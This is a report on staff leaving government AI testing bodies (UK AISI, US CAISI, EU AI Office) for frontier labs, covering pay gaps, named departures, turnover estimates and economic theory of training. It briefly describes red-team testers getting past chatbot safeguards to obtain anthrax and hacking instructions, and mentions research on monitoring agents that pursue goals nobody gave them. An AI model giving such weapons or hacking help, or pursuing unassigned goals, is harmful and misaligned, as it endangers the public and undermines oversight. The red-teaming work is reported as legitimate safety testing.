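# Staff moves from government AI bodies to frontier AI companies, and the value of paying for public technical posts

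## What government AI bodies do, whom they employ and what they pay

Government AI bodies are public institutes and offices that test, study or oversee the most advanced artificial intelligence. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office. All three examine the products of a few companies known as frontier labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also compete with these labs for staff, because the labs would gladly hire most of the people who can test whether a new model would help someone build a weapon, often at several times the salary. Some do leave for the labs, so treasuries and charitable funders that pay for technical posts need to know what they get when the person in the post leaves.

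In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which set out the plan for AISI under its original name, the UK government gave reasons not to leave testing to the labs. It argued that developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality, that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge only a state holds, and that governments cannot write effective rules for a technology they do not understand. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that government was trying to catch up.

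### Only the EU office has legal powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023. According to its *About* page, its staff test leading models before and after release, brief policymakers in Britain and allied countries, research ways to make models safer and distribute more than £15 million in grants. Much of the testing is red teaming, in which researchers attack a model's safeguards as a criminal or a hostile state might. A New York Times story carried by the Indian Express in May 2026 described four AISI experts who sent a chatbot thousands of automated questions until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. The red team also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in only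 about six hours. It shares such findings with the company, which tries to fix the fault.

AISI has no regulatory power to make a company do that, or even to make it hand over the model. Access depends on voluntary agreements, which looked fragile in autumn 2026. In September AISI disclosed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Journalists reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was over. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A House of Commons committee has since called for a separate regulator with legal powers to pause risky training or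 prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Under the committee's proposal, AISI would supply the technical evidence.

CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* listed its new tasks: to make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and help industry write voluntary standards. Its scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to the August 2026 Financial Express report *Who is Arvind Raman?*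 Nothing on the list of tasks allows CAISI to fine a company or stop a release. The Commerce Department does have binding powers, and in June 2026 it temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic.

By November 2026 the American centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most writing about it still uses the abbreviation CAISI. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), found that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House.

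The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It can begin with a request for information, a formal demand for documents that states its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office may evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. It can also order a company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses to provide data, give access or comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico. The office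 sent its first requests in late August 2026. It asked more than 30 companies about their training data and copyright, and sent separate requests about safety and security to developers that included some of the most advanced.

These differences affect how an official who hopes to work at a lab could favour it. Someone at the AI Office has a say over fines, which affect the lab's income. A tester at AISI or CAISI has no such power and could favour the lab only through the testing, by choosing what to look for, how thoroughly to test and how to word the result. However, the two institutes depend on labs for access to models, and a lab that dislikes their findings could decline to share its next one.

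### Headcounts and budgets

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI had roughly 100 employees. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, strategy and operations teams. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which had just recruited its chief executive from AISI, said the institute had grown from dozens to hundreds of staff. The New York Times figure probably leaves out non-technical staff. The technical staff come from universities, non-profit organisations, the intelligence services and AI labs. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI.

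AISI says it receives £66 million per financial year, plus priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. The press has reported larger sums, which must cover several years. Mint's *AI oversight* (September 2026) reports that the government granted it £240 million in 2025, and the New York Times reported £360 million in government backing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October 2026.

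AISI's funding has been more stable than its place in government. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that housed AISI and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. Staff have reasons to leave other than pay. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

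CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before the House of Representatives would give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. At the end of November, AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) still put CAISI's allocation at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's. CAISI's whole budget would pay about 50 people at the highest salary AISI offers below its senior leaders, about $195,000, with nothing left for pensions, offices or computing.

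The EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). By August 2026 a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to a Swedish report, *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS). Most of these staff work outside the safety unit, which supervises the most powerful models. The office's six units also promote AI research and AI "for societal good". Estimates of the safety unit's size from the week its powers began were about 35 people (Dagens PS), 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and 37 (tportal). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported "an additional 38 people" for the AI Office, which is so close to the other estimates that it may refer to the same unit rather than to new recruits.

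The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted that unit to have 100 people. Recruitment has been slow, and the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the Commission's rigid employment rules, pressure to balance nationalities among member states, and pay.

### The pay gap

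Gardhouse and colleagues compared salaries at four kinds of employer. One is METR, an American non-profit of about 30 people that tests whether AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own. The figures are annual base pay in US dollars, excluding company shares.

| Employer | Senior technical roles | Policy and legal roles | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (Brussels) | $52,000–109,000 | $52,000–109,000 | Official Commission salary grades |
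| AISI (London) | $126,000–175,000 | Policy $49,000–74,000; legal $58,000–101,000 | Civil service pay bands and AISI's published salary ranges |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 | No figure | Pay on offer for roles such as research engineer |
| Leading AI companies (European offices) | $241,000–422,000, some roles above $724,000 | About $199,000–290,000 | Salary reports on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google |

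At the midpoint of each range, a frontier AI company pays a senior technical employee about 2.2 times what AISI pays and about four times what the AI Office pays. The comparison is rough because the company figures come from websites where employees report their own pay, and because METR recruits in a more expensive labour market than London or Brussels. The AISI range may also be a little low, since the New York Times reported a ceiling of £145,000, or about $195,000, for everyone below the senior leaders. The companies' range still starts nearly 25% above that ceiling.

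The pay gap between AISI and the companies is proportionally wider for policy staff than for engineers. The midpoint of the companies' range for policy and legal work is about four times the midpoint of AISI's range for policy. On salary alone, a policy official who understands how government tests AI has a stronger reason to leave than the researchers on whom discussion of staff losses tends to focus.

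Shares can matter far more than salary. The New York Times reported that many AISI staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, sums that only make sense if they include equity. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined AISI, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a possible $900 billion. At that valuation, shares worth $50,000 at the start of 2023 would be worth about $11 million before dilution from later share issues, a gain no public salary could have matched. New recruits get shares at today's price, though, so past gains overstate what they can expect.

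### How AISI pays and hires outside the usual rules

The British institute pays its technical staff more than the AI Office does partly by splitting the salary in two. Technical job advertisements quote a total package made up of a "base salary" and a "technical talent allowance", as the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page explains. The allowance arrives in the monthly pay like any other salary, and staff may spend it as they wish. (In the table above, "base pay" means salary before equity, so AISI's figure there probably includes the allowance.)

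The split does affect pensions, because AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of the base salary alone. If half of a £145,000 package were base salary, AISI would contribute about £21,000, or 14.5 per cent of the whole package. A comparison of salaries leaves out this benefit.

Salaries are a modest part of AISI's costs. A hundred technical staff at the £145,000 ceiling would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions and payroll taxes, about 22 per cent of the £66 million budget. Raising those hundred people's salaries from the middle of AISI's range to the middle of the companies' range would cost roughly another £14 million a year. The budget could in principle cover that, but AISI would then pay its engineers far more than is normal in the civil service, and the companies could still offer shares on top of salary.

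Slow hiring was another obstacle. British civil servants are normally hired through fair and open competition, which takes much longer than hiring at a lab, where a candidate can go from application to first day in about a week. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments, may exempt a post from open competition under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act if the needs of the service justify it. AISI approached the Commission in 2024 and argued that it had to build a team quickly, with skills unavailable elsewhere in government.

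This led to a pilot of "Class Approvals", according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). These let AISI recruit a small number of people, with limits on the type of role and the method of selection, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported back on how it used the approvals. The Commission was satisfied with the results, so it enlarged the allowance and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. As a safeguard, it publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above.

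The Commission describes such exceptions as a way to obtain specialist skills "for a fixed period". It does not give the length of AISI's contracts, and some technical staff may have been hired another way, but the phrase implies that some departures are planned and should not count as failures. The New York Times found that AISI staff speak of a government "tour of duty". In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty".

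### What leaves with the employee

Economists and funders use a few terms for this problem. *Outbound turnover* means staff leaving a government AI body, mainly for frontier labs in the cases that cause concern. AISI has already lost senior staff, and its careers page carries endorsements from a former chief scientist and a former research director. The *revolving door* is movement in either direction between a regulator and the firms it oversees, so it includes Leung's move from OpenAI into government. *Capacity spending* is public or philanthropic money that pays for technical staff in government and their training. It covers AISI's salaries and the five days a year that AISI gives each employee for learning.

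The *counterfactual impact* of a payment is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a foundation pays £145,000 for a year of one tester's time. If the Treasury would otherwise have paid for the same person, the foundation has saved the Treasury £145,000 but added no testing. If the post would otherwise have been empty, the foundation has added a year of testing. If the tester would otherwise have worked on safety at a lab, the loss of that work reduces the payment's impact.

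If the tester joins a lab after eighteen months, the government loses their skills and must recruit a successor at a salary that has already made hiring difficult. It keeps the finished evaluations and any software the tester helped write. AISI publishes its own testing tools, such as Inspect, for anyone to use. The lab gains an employee who knows what government testers look for and could use that knowledge to make its models safer or to help them pass the tests.

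## The record of departures from government AI bodies

Government AI bodies do not announce most departures, so the record must come from news reports, staff profiles and personal websites. The table below covers 14 people who left such a body, or an advisory post close to one, between 2023 and December 2026. It sorts them by their work in government and their first relevant destination on record.

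| Role in government | Frontier lab | Non-profit or university | Elsewhere in government | No destination reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Tomek Korbak, Ollie Matthews | Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau, David Krueger | – | – |
| Directors | Elizabeth Kelly | – | Oliver Ilott, Adam Beaumont | Chris Fall |
| Policy staff and political advisers | Matt Clifford | Nitarshan Rajkumar, Peter Wallich, Henry de Zoete | – | – |

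Only four of the 14 people who left went to a lab, and two of those four had been technical staff. A lab that hires a model tester gains something different from one that hires a former adviser to the prime minister, but people often discuss the four moves in public as a single problem.

### Testers who joined the labs

Korbak and Matthews, both now at OpenAI, are the clearest examples of the departures a treasury fears when it pays for a technical post. At AISI, Korbak worked on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and on AI control, the study of how to prevent serious harm from a model that may be working against its developers. At OpenAI he monitors AI agents for signs that they are pursuing goals nobody gave them, according to *Tomek Korbak*, a profile published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Matthews moved from AISI's control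 team to OpenAI's alignment team and still specialises in control and red teaming, according to another MATS profile.

Neither profile gives a reason for the move, so attributing it to pay would be a guess. Both researchers do much the same kind of work as before, so the public has not lost their safety research altogether, as it would have if they had gone to make models more capable. However, OpenAI now sets their priorities, and the British government can no longer ask them to test a rival's model.

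Before he joined AISI, Korbak had also worked at Anthropic, where he trained models to be honest. AISI did not have to teach him how a lab works, and it could use what he had learned at Anthropic until he left. He moved from one company to another by way of government, unlike a civil servant whom the state trains and a company then hires.

Someone can list a lab on their CV without having left a government AI body. On a personal website, Alex Remedios describes doing control research on Anthropic's coding tool as part of the company's fellowship programme, and spending "the rest of the time" at AISI evaluating frontier models. A count of departures based on Anthropic's list of fellows would wrongly include Remedios.

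Paul Christiano is harder to classify. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center, and became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Axios wrote in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that Christiano "served" at CAISI, as though he had left, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a current senior technical adviser there. The foundation said he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

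According to the foundation, CAISI has kept Christiano but can no longer use him for the evaluations he had worked on since the institute's early days. Because he has not left, the table omits him, and a count of departures would miss this loss.

### The researchers who started a non-profit

More researchers are known to have left AISI for one charity than for any other single employer. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind and joined AISI in April 2024 as research director, later becoming chief scientist. In his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, he said he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a non-profit to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

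Irving did not complain about pay or bureaucracy in the post. He called AISI his favourite job so far, thought the friction of working in government had eased, and invited experienced researchers to apply for his position. He is staying on as an adviser and helping to recruit his successor, so he would be unlikely to air grievances in public, and the post is only weak evidence that he had none. But he could presumably have gone back to a lab if money had been his main reason for leaving.

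The new organisation, Resolution, named two other members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, among its founders, and said that more researchers from the team were joining, without giving a number. The team had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million grant programme. UK AISI said the programme took on its first grantees in February 2026 and was funding 60 projects. Members of the team were therefore leaving within months of the first awards, and AISI needed other people who could judge the results.

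Resolution's founders considered joining a lab and gave two reasons for staying out. They thought they might need to "yell" if their research showed that alignment was harder than companies hoped, and that speaking out would be easier from outside. They also thought safety research in the labs had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that newcomers with other ideas get drawn into urgent work.

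Irving's view changed while he was in government. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the safety research he cared about was best done inside a company, with its computing power and access to the newest models. He now calls that "a bad take" and blames his "AI lab blinders". His time at AISI seems to have made him less inclined to work for a lab, the opposite of what people usually expect from the revolving door.

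Matching the labs' salaries would probably not have kept this group, since the founders had already decided against the labs. They wanted independence and a large organisation devoted to theory. Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million at first. Even the lower sum is more than AISI's annual budget of about $89 million. Its founders admit that the field is short of experienced researchers and that their own recruitment may make the shortage worse. A foundation that pays for technical posts in government and also gives to such non-profits could end up funding competing offers to the same researchers.

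David Krueger's departure, an earlier technical one, is less well documented. He was a research director at AISI's forerunner, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in 2023. He joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit, in 2024, according to the acknowledgements in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a paper he co-wrote. Board seats are seldom full-time jobs, so this shows where he took his experience but not necessarily who paid him.

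### Directors

Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic comes closest to what critics of the revolving door worry about, because she had dealt with the company while in office. Kelly became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and left a year later. In that time, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to her Concordia speaker biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*.

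An official in Kelly's position could go easy on a future employer by accepting less access to its models or less time to test them. There is no public evidence that she did, and the institute had no power to make Anthropic accept stricter terms. She left about two weeks after Donald Trump became president, when senior officials from the previous administration usually leave. She had worked on economic policy at the White House before running the institute, which lost a negotiator with good contacts rather than a model tester when she left.

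The directors of the British institute have all come from government and, so far, have returned to it. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, left in 2025 when he was promoted to interim director general for AI at the department that then housed AISI, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His replacement, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and returned there in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

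AISI's changes of director therefore provide almost no evidence about competition from the labs. Losing a director to another part of government still disrupts an institute, because staff must adjust to new priorities and companies to a new contact, but the government keeps the expertise. Ilott's promotion may even have helped AISI by putting someone who understood its work in charge of wider AI policy.

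### Advisers and policy staff

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic caused the biggest row in Britain, although he was a political adviser rather than a model tester. He represented the prime minister in preparations for the Bletchley Park summit, wrote the government's plan for AI, and was the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2025, when he left for personal reasons, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). In early September 2026, he became Anthropic's managing director for international affairs. The Stack reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America.

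The row was about Clifford remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on research, while working for Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, called the combination a "clear conflict of interest". A government department had already reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, but Clifford resigned from ARIA within days. Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* that he had agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a replacement, and that Onwurah still wanted to know what checks the government had made.

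Anthropic presumably hired Clifford for his knowledge of how governments make decisions and of the people who make them. This could help the company influence policy, which is a reasonable concern. But the hire took no evaluation skills away from AISI, and paying AISI's engineers more would not have prevented it.

Nitarshan Rajkumar is closer to the borderline between policy and technical work. He had been an AI researcher and software engineer before joining the government, where he helped create AISI as a policy adviser. He left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024), and his announcement named no new employer. In November 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* listed him as a visiting fellow at Oxford, a doctoral student at Cambridge and a vice-chair of the group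 drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. His work on the code gave the EU the benefit of what he had learned in the UK government. He may have changed jobs since that profile.

Others from the policy side went to non-profit organisations. Peter Wallich, formerly a senior AI risk adviser at AISI, now manages research programmes and mentors safety researchers at the Constellation Institute, an American charity, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. The Cooperative AI Foundation also recruited its chief executive from AISI. Tom Reed, a former government colleague of Irving's, interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

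Some people who leave government later return. Henry de Zoete advised the prime minister on AI and helped to set up AISI, then left in July 2024, when the government changed, and took a fellowship at Oxford (Oxford Martin School, *Henry de Zoete*). In 2025 he would have counted as a loss, but he returned in March 2026 as a part-time AI and investment adviser (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). Five months later he became AISI's director.

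### Dismissals and removals

The US government has also forced staff out. News reports in February 2025 said that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, planned to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are mostly recent recruits with weaker job protection. In early March it reportedly dismissed 73, so articles that present the planned figure as the result overstate the cuts roughly sevenfold. Both figures cover all of NIST, so neither measures the loss at the AI institute. But the institute was more exposed than older parts of the agency because it was only about a year old and many of its recruits would have been on probation.

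In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but dropped him before he had properly started. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports the department's explanation that it decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that the administration asked him to resign because of his past work at Anthropic.

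If the Post's version is right, government lost a frontier researcher because it distrusted the experience that qualified him for the job. There are legitimate reasons to be wary of a director who comes from a company the centre tests, but a blanket objection would rule out many of the people who know how frontier models work. Others at the labs would also learn that giving up their job for a public post is risky.

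The department instead appointed Chris Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, though Axios called the departure abrupt. No account of his departure mentions an AI lab. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of CAISI, and the department expected to name a permanent head within weeks.

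### From the labs into government

Some of AISI's most senior staff came from frontier AI companies. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, was at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Korbak came from Anthropic. Katarina Slama, an AISI scientist, had previously worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, according to her entry in LLMpeople, an unofficial directory of AI researchers.

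Irving explained his choice in *Why I joined AISI*, soon after he arrived. He still thought direct technical work on safety was critically important, but he argued that coordination between developers, governments and the public was important too and had too few people working on it. Only a government could offer him that kind of work, which helped AISI compete for someone the labs could pay far more.

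At least four named people have joined Britain's AISI from frontier labs, and two named technical staff have left it for one, with Korbak in both groups. These counts don't show that AISI gains more staff from frontier labs than it loses to them, because arrivals are easier to find. An institute has good reason to publicize a senior arrival from OpenAI but no reason to publicize a departure to it.

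Senior recruits can also become less available without leaving. In August 2025 Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's AI adviser and began to divide her time between Downing Street and the institute. This probably gave AISI more influence over policy but left her less time for its work.

### No turnover rate, and how to estimate one

AISI does not appear to have published a turnover rate (the number of people who leave in a year divided by the average number employed), and there is no reliable public rate for CAISI or the EU AI Office either. The table lists nobody from the EU AI Office, probably because few people have looked for departures there. The office's pay and slow recruitment give little reason to think its staff are unusually likely to stay.

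The nearest official figures cover the whole of AISI's former parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had about 100 joiners and 30 leavers on its payroll in the financial year 2023/24, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. Another answer on Parallel Parliament gives a total of 148 leavers since the department's records began. Neither answer separates AISI from the rest of the department or engineers from other officials, and neither gives the headcount needed to calculate a departure rate.

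Even with good data, AISI's growth would complicate any calculation of its turnover. If an institute starts the year with 60 staff, ends it with 140 and loses 20 during the year, its turnover is 20 per cent of the average headcount of 100, but 33 per cent of the starting headcount. Average tenure is also misleading, because AISI was only three years old in late 2026. Nobody could have left after four years, so the average stay of those who had left was bound to look short.

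A freedom-of-information request could obtain better numbers. It would need to cover quarterly headcount, joiners and leavers, with technical staff listed separately and expired fixed-term contracts distinguished from resignations. AISI's transfer to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 would have to be excluded from both departures and recruitment, or all of the institute's staff would be counted as leavers. Employers do not always know where people go next, so data on destinations would probably still have to come from other sources.

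Author lists can be used to estimate both staff turnover and the share of staff who move to labs. An investigator would list everyone named as AISI staff in its papers from one period, then look for each person a year later in newer papers, staff pages and professional profiles. Some people would not be found, so each estimate should be a range. For example, of 40 authors, 24 might still be at AISI, eight might have new employers, including three at labs, and eight might be missing. Between eight and 16 people would then have left, a turnover of 20 to 40 per cent, and between three and 11, or 7.5 to 27.5 per cent, would have gone to labs. With ranges this wide, tracing the missing eight would be more useful than adding another 40 names.

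A real set of lists shows how easily the method can go wrong. AISI helps run the secretariat of an international scientific review of AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, named eight AISI people in the secretariat. Four of them were still listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* in October, and two in the *Second Key Update* in November. If people left at a constant rate, the October list would imply that 60 per cent leave each year, and the November list 81 per cent.

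Neither percentage is a believable turnover rate for AISI. The secretariat organises the review and does not test models, and its members may have moved to other teams in the institute once the main report was out. Because there were only eight names, two people changing assignments in a month moved the estimate by 21 percentage points. The exercise would work better with technical papers and several dozen authors, but the investigator would still need to check where each missing person had gone.

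Author lists are also an imperfect record of who left and when. Papers often list people under the institution where they did the work, so someone may appear as AISI staff months after leaving. People who arrive and leave between two lists appear on neither, so the shortest stays are missed. Testers whose work is secret may never appear. For CAISI, the 2024 leadership team is a possible starting point. The U.S. Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named seven people, including Kelly and Christiano. But with only seven people, all executives chosen under one president, the list is a poor guide to how long engineers stay under the next president.

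Famous cases are an even worse guide, because people become known for reasons connected with their leaving. Directors and advisers make the news, and they often leave when governments change. The two technical moves to OpenAI are on record because both researchers have profiles with a programme that draws mentors from lab safety teams. A tester who went to a bank or back to a university laboratory would be much harder to find, as would a colleague who stayed at AISI and never published. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has employed others who have since left, so the two known moves to labs represent less than 2 per cent of everyone who has held such a post. That figure is a minimum, and the true share could be many times higher.

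## What economic theory predicts when trained officials can leave for industry

Too few moves from AISI to frontier labs are on record to show how the chance of a lab job affects an institute or its staff. Economists have studied the same situation in other fields since the 1960s. Some of their models deal with who pays to train a worker who may leave, and others with how officials behave when they hope to work for the industry they oversee.

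### Who pays for skills that other employers want

The American economist Gary Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, divided on-the-job training into two kinds. General training makes a worker at least as productive at other employers as at the one that provides it. Specific training is worth more to the employer that provides it than to anyone else. In his model employers compete freely for staff and workers take the best offer, so wages settle at the value of what each worker produces. An employer that trains someone in their first year then breaks even when

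MP + G = W + C.

MP is the value of the work the trainee could have done in the first year if they hadn't trained, W is that year's wage, and C is the full cost of the training, including lost work. G is the employer's later gain, the present value of what the trained worker will produce beyond their wages.

When training is useful to other employers, they bid the trained worker's wage up to the full value of the work. The original employer therefore earns no later return on the training, and breaks even only if the first-year wage equals the value of that year's work minus the cost of training. Suppose a new tester could do £100,000 of work in the first year and the training costs £30,000. The employer breaks even only if the tester accepts £70,000. If it pays £100,000, it loses £30,000 even if the tester stays, because it must pay the market wage in later years to keep them.

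Governments often pay for training and then offer less than the market wage. Becker's example was the American military, which taught recruits to fly and repair aircraft. Recruits signed up readily for skilled jobs, but the more civilian skills they learned, the less likely they were to re-enlist. Well over 90 per cent of America's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

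AISI is in a milder version of this position because many of its senior people, such as Geoffrey Irving and Tomek Korbak, already knew how to do machine learning research when they arrived. When such people leave, AISI still loses what it spent on hiring them. Becker counted the cost of finding, interviewing and testing a recruit as a specific investment, since its value disappears when the recruit goes.

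An employer can pay for specific training and keep the gain, because rivals will not bid for a skill they cannot use. But the employer loses its investment if the worker quits, so Becker expected sensible employers to pay specifically trained staff more than they could earn elsewhere. Government AI bodies also invest in specific knowledge, but they pay their technical staff less than frontier AI companies would.

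### Why some employers pay for general training anyway

Many firms do pay for general training. In *Beyond Becker*, Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) explained why by dropping Becker's assumption of a perfectly competitive labour market. Their best evidence came from German apprenticeships, which follow a set curriculum and end in an outside exam, so most of the skills are useful to other firms. In 1991, by a conservative estimate, German firms with more than 500 employees spent about DM 7,500 a year more on each apprentice than the apprentice's work was worth.

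In the simplest version of their model, workers cannot pay for training and the employer chooses how much to give. More training raises the worker's output, but it also raises the wage needed to keep them. The employer trains up to the point τ where

c′(τ) = f′(τ) − w′(τ).

Here c is the cost of training, f is output, w is the wage, and the dash marks the effect of a little more training. The employer stops adding training when spending another pound on it would widen the gap between output and wage by less than a pound.

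Suppose training that costs £30,000 raises a tester's yearly output from £100,000 to £150,000. If the wage needed to keep them rises from £90,000 to £110,000, the employer's yearly margin grows from £10,000 to £40,000, which recovers the cost in a year. If that wage rises to £140,000, the margin stays at £10,000 and the employer never recovers the cost. Acemoglu and Pischke found that employers have a reason to train workers they underpay only if the underpayment grows as the workers become more skilled.

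It can grow when changing jobs is slow and costly, or when other employers cannot see how able or well trained someone is. Neither protects AISI much, because its testing tools are public and the labs see its red team's findings. The civil service pay ceiling does not help either, because AISI has to pay enough to persuade a tester to stay. If a lab offers £300,000, AISI gains from paying £145,000 only until the tester accepts the offer.

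Acemoglu and Pischke's other explanation suits AISI better. Specific knowledge can make a general skill more valuable to the employer that supplies both.

### Which of AISI's skills a lab would pay for

Building evaluations, attacking a model's safeguards, running experiments on AI agents and writing the software that scores the results are all general skills. A tester who learns to use Inspect, AISI's public toolkit, can use it immediately at OpenAI or a university.

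Classified knowledge about threats is much more specific to the employer. An official who has read intelligence on how a hostile group tried to make a weapon cannot lawfully share it with a new employer. But it improves the official's work at AISI, because it shows which steps real attackers fail at and so which questions a test should put to a chatbot. An equally skilled engineer without a security clearance would have to guess. By Acemoglu and Pischke's reasoning, AISI gets the best return on general training by giving it to people who already have this kind of knowledge.

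Knowledge of how government departments make decisions is harder to classify. It includes knowing which official can stop a proposal and what evidence a minister will accept. A lab's research team would have little use for this knowledge, but its government affairs team would find it useful, as Anthropic's hiring of Matt Clifford suggests.

Familiarity with the government's own tests counts as general under Becker's definition, although people can acquire it only in government. It may be worth more to a company facing the tests than to the institute that runs them. If so, the company can outbid the institute even if both have the same budget.

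### Exit prospects can raise effort or buy silence

An official who expects to leave may work differently long before leaving. *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Yeon-Koo Che, 1995) models a regulator who decides how hard to work, knowing that the firm she oversees may later hire her or offer her a secret deal.

Che found that the prospect of an industry job can benefit the government. A regulator may build skills to impress the industry that also make her better at regulating, and she may regulate more aggressively to show the firm how capable she is. He also found a case for tolerating some collusion. A regulator who hopes to be rewarded for staying silent must first find something the firm wants hidden, so she monitors harder, and the government benefits whenever the deal falls through.

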